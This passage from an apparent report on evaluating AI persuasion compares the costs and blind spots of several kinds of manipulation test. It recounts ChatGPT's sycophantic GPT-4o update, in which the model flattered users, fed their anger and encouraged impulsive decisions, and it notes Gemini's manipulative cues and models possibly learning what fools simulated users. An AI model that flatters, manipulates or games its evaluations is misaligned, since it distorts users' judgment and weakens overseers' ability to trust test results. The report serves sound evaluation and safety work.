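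| Harm a test could avert | $800 million | $6 billion | $100 million |
| Expected benefit | $160 million | $300 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the test | $2 million | $5 million | $0.1 million |
| Net value | $158 million | $295 million | $9.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar | $80 | $60 | $100 |

If the company has time for only one test, it should choose the biology test, which has the highest net value. If money is the limit, the manipulation test should come first because it is cheap. All three tests are worth far more than they cost, so a company with $7.1 million to spend should run them all.

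A higher chance of crossing the threshold would not by itself change the order by net value. Even if the model were certain to become harmfully manipulative, the expected benefit of the manipulation test would be only $100 million, less than that of the hacking test. But even at a 10% chance, the manipulation test would rank above the hacking test if the harm it could avert were about 16 times as large, for example if the total harm were $4 billion and the test averted 40% of it.

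The ranking by benefit per dollar changes more easily. If the manipulation trial followed people for a year and cost $1 million, its benefit would fall to $10 per dollar spent, the lowest of the three tests.

Whether social skill outpaces general competence affects only the chance of crossing the threshold. With these numbers, faster progress in persuasion would make a cheap trial even more worthwhile, but would not justify skipping the biology test to run it.

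### What each kind of test misses

| Test | Cost | Speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief questions | Very low | Minutes to hours | Whether the model can influence anyone |
| Simulated users | Low | Hours | How real people resist, and how long effects last |
| Human trials | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | Days to weeks, longer with follow-up | Influence that builds up over months, and subjects outside the trial |
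| Monitoring of real use | High, but shared across many dangers | Continuous, but only after release | Influence that users don't notice, and use on other people's computers |

Belief questions are the easiest test to run on every version of a model, but they could be badly misleading as a test of manipulation. OpenAI's o3 failed to work out a computer program's goals, yet it persuaded real people at least as well as human persuaders did. A low score on belief questions would therefore not justify skipping a persuasion trial.

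Simulated users at least respond to what the model writes. But they give in more easily than people do, and Gemini used manipulative cues more often with them than with real participants. Tests with simulated users may therefore exaggerate both how well a model manipulates and how often it tries. These tests are more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for judging whether either is dangerous, and even the comparison could be wrong if the newer version has learned what works on simulated users.

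Human trials measure influence directly, with a control group. But they usually involve a single conversation with someone who has agreed to take part, so they provide little evidence about a companion chatbot that a lonely person talks to every night. Monitoring covers those relationships, but it has no control group, so if a user gradually changes political sides, the company can't tell whether its chatbot contributed. The company also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers.

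OpenAI combines quick and slow tests for the dangers it tracks. It runs automated tests on every covered model before release, and checks the results with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and reviews by outside experts. For manipulation, the quick test could use simulated users and the deep dive could be a trial with real people. This would work only if the quick results predict the slow ones. Researchers could find out by running both tests on the same 20 or so model versions. Until they do, a reassuring result from simulated users is little evidence of how a model would affect real people.

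### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing the framework that omitted persuasion, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Barnes warned in 2021 that customer feedback carried this risk.

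OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

The user test measured the wrong outcome, since people often like being flattered. A better test would have measured how flattery affected their judgment. For example, testers could ask one group to discuss a seriously flawed business plan with the old version and another group to discuss it with the new one, then compare how each group's confidence in the plan changed.

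Agreeing with people takes no unusual skill at inferring what they think or building arguments. The ChatGPT update mattered because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If it had led one in 10,000 of them to make a bad decision, it would have affected 50,000 people. The real number is unknown because OpenAI did not report how many users changed their beliefs or behavior.

Keeping persuasion in the Preparedness Framework would probably not have stopped the release, because a test of how well a model argues doesn't measure how readily it agrees. Monitoring worked better, but it worked within days because the flattery was so obvious that users complained and shared examples. A model that subtly favored one product or political party would give users much less to complain about. People in the British experiments were also poor at noticing when their partner's claims were false.

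### What would make a useful early warning

Testers could compare each new model's social scores with the scores its general ability predicts. They would need separate comparisons for mind-modeling and persuasion, because a model can improve at one without the other. If persuasion scores kept rising faster than predicted, developers could no longer rely on general benchmarks for adequate warning and would need to test persuasion more often.

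They also need rules for when to run a human trial. After a post-training run, Google DeepMind checks whether a model has meaningful new capabilities, using information such as its size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. This check could miss a version that had become more persuasive or more flattering but scored no better on those benchmarks. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. It doesn't ordinarily require new safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the "high" threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

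METR's template is broader. It calls for light tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, and after every phase of post-training. That schedule suits automated tests, but a human trial at every doubling would be wasteful. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, a doubling adds about half a point of persuasion:

1.59 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.48

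If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting such a small gain would take about 43,000 people per version. Detecting a 3.5-point gain, like the one between two versions of GPT-4o, would take about 800. Human trials are therefore better suited to measuring the effects of tenfold increases in computation and large changes in post-training.

Developers would still have to decide which changes in post-training are large enough to warrant a human trial. Some could trigger a trial automatically, such as a new reward based on users' ratings or a new ability to remember past conversations. Others might show up in cheap automated measures. In the British experiments, models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and a computer can count claims in simulated conversations. Testers could also measure how often a model agrees with a user's mistake. A sharp rise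 in either number from one version to the next would be a reason to pay for a human trial.

Efficacy and propensity need separate tests on different versions of the model. To measure efficacy, testers should use a version that doesn't refuse requests and give it the most effective instructions they can find. OpenAI already removes most refusals when it tests for the dangers it tracks. To measure propensity, testers should use the version the public will get and make ordinary requests, without asking it to persuade anyone.

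The two results also call for different responses. If a model is dangerously persuasive only when someone tells it to be, the developer can restrict what people use it for and protect its weights from theft. If it flatters or pressures people without being told to, the developer needs to change its training, even if the model is no more persuasive than the one it replaces.
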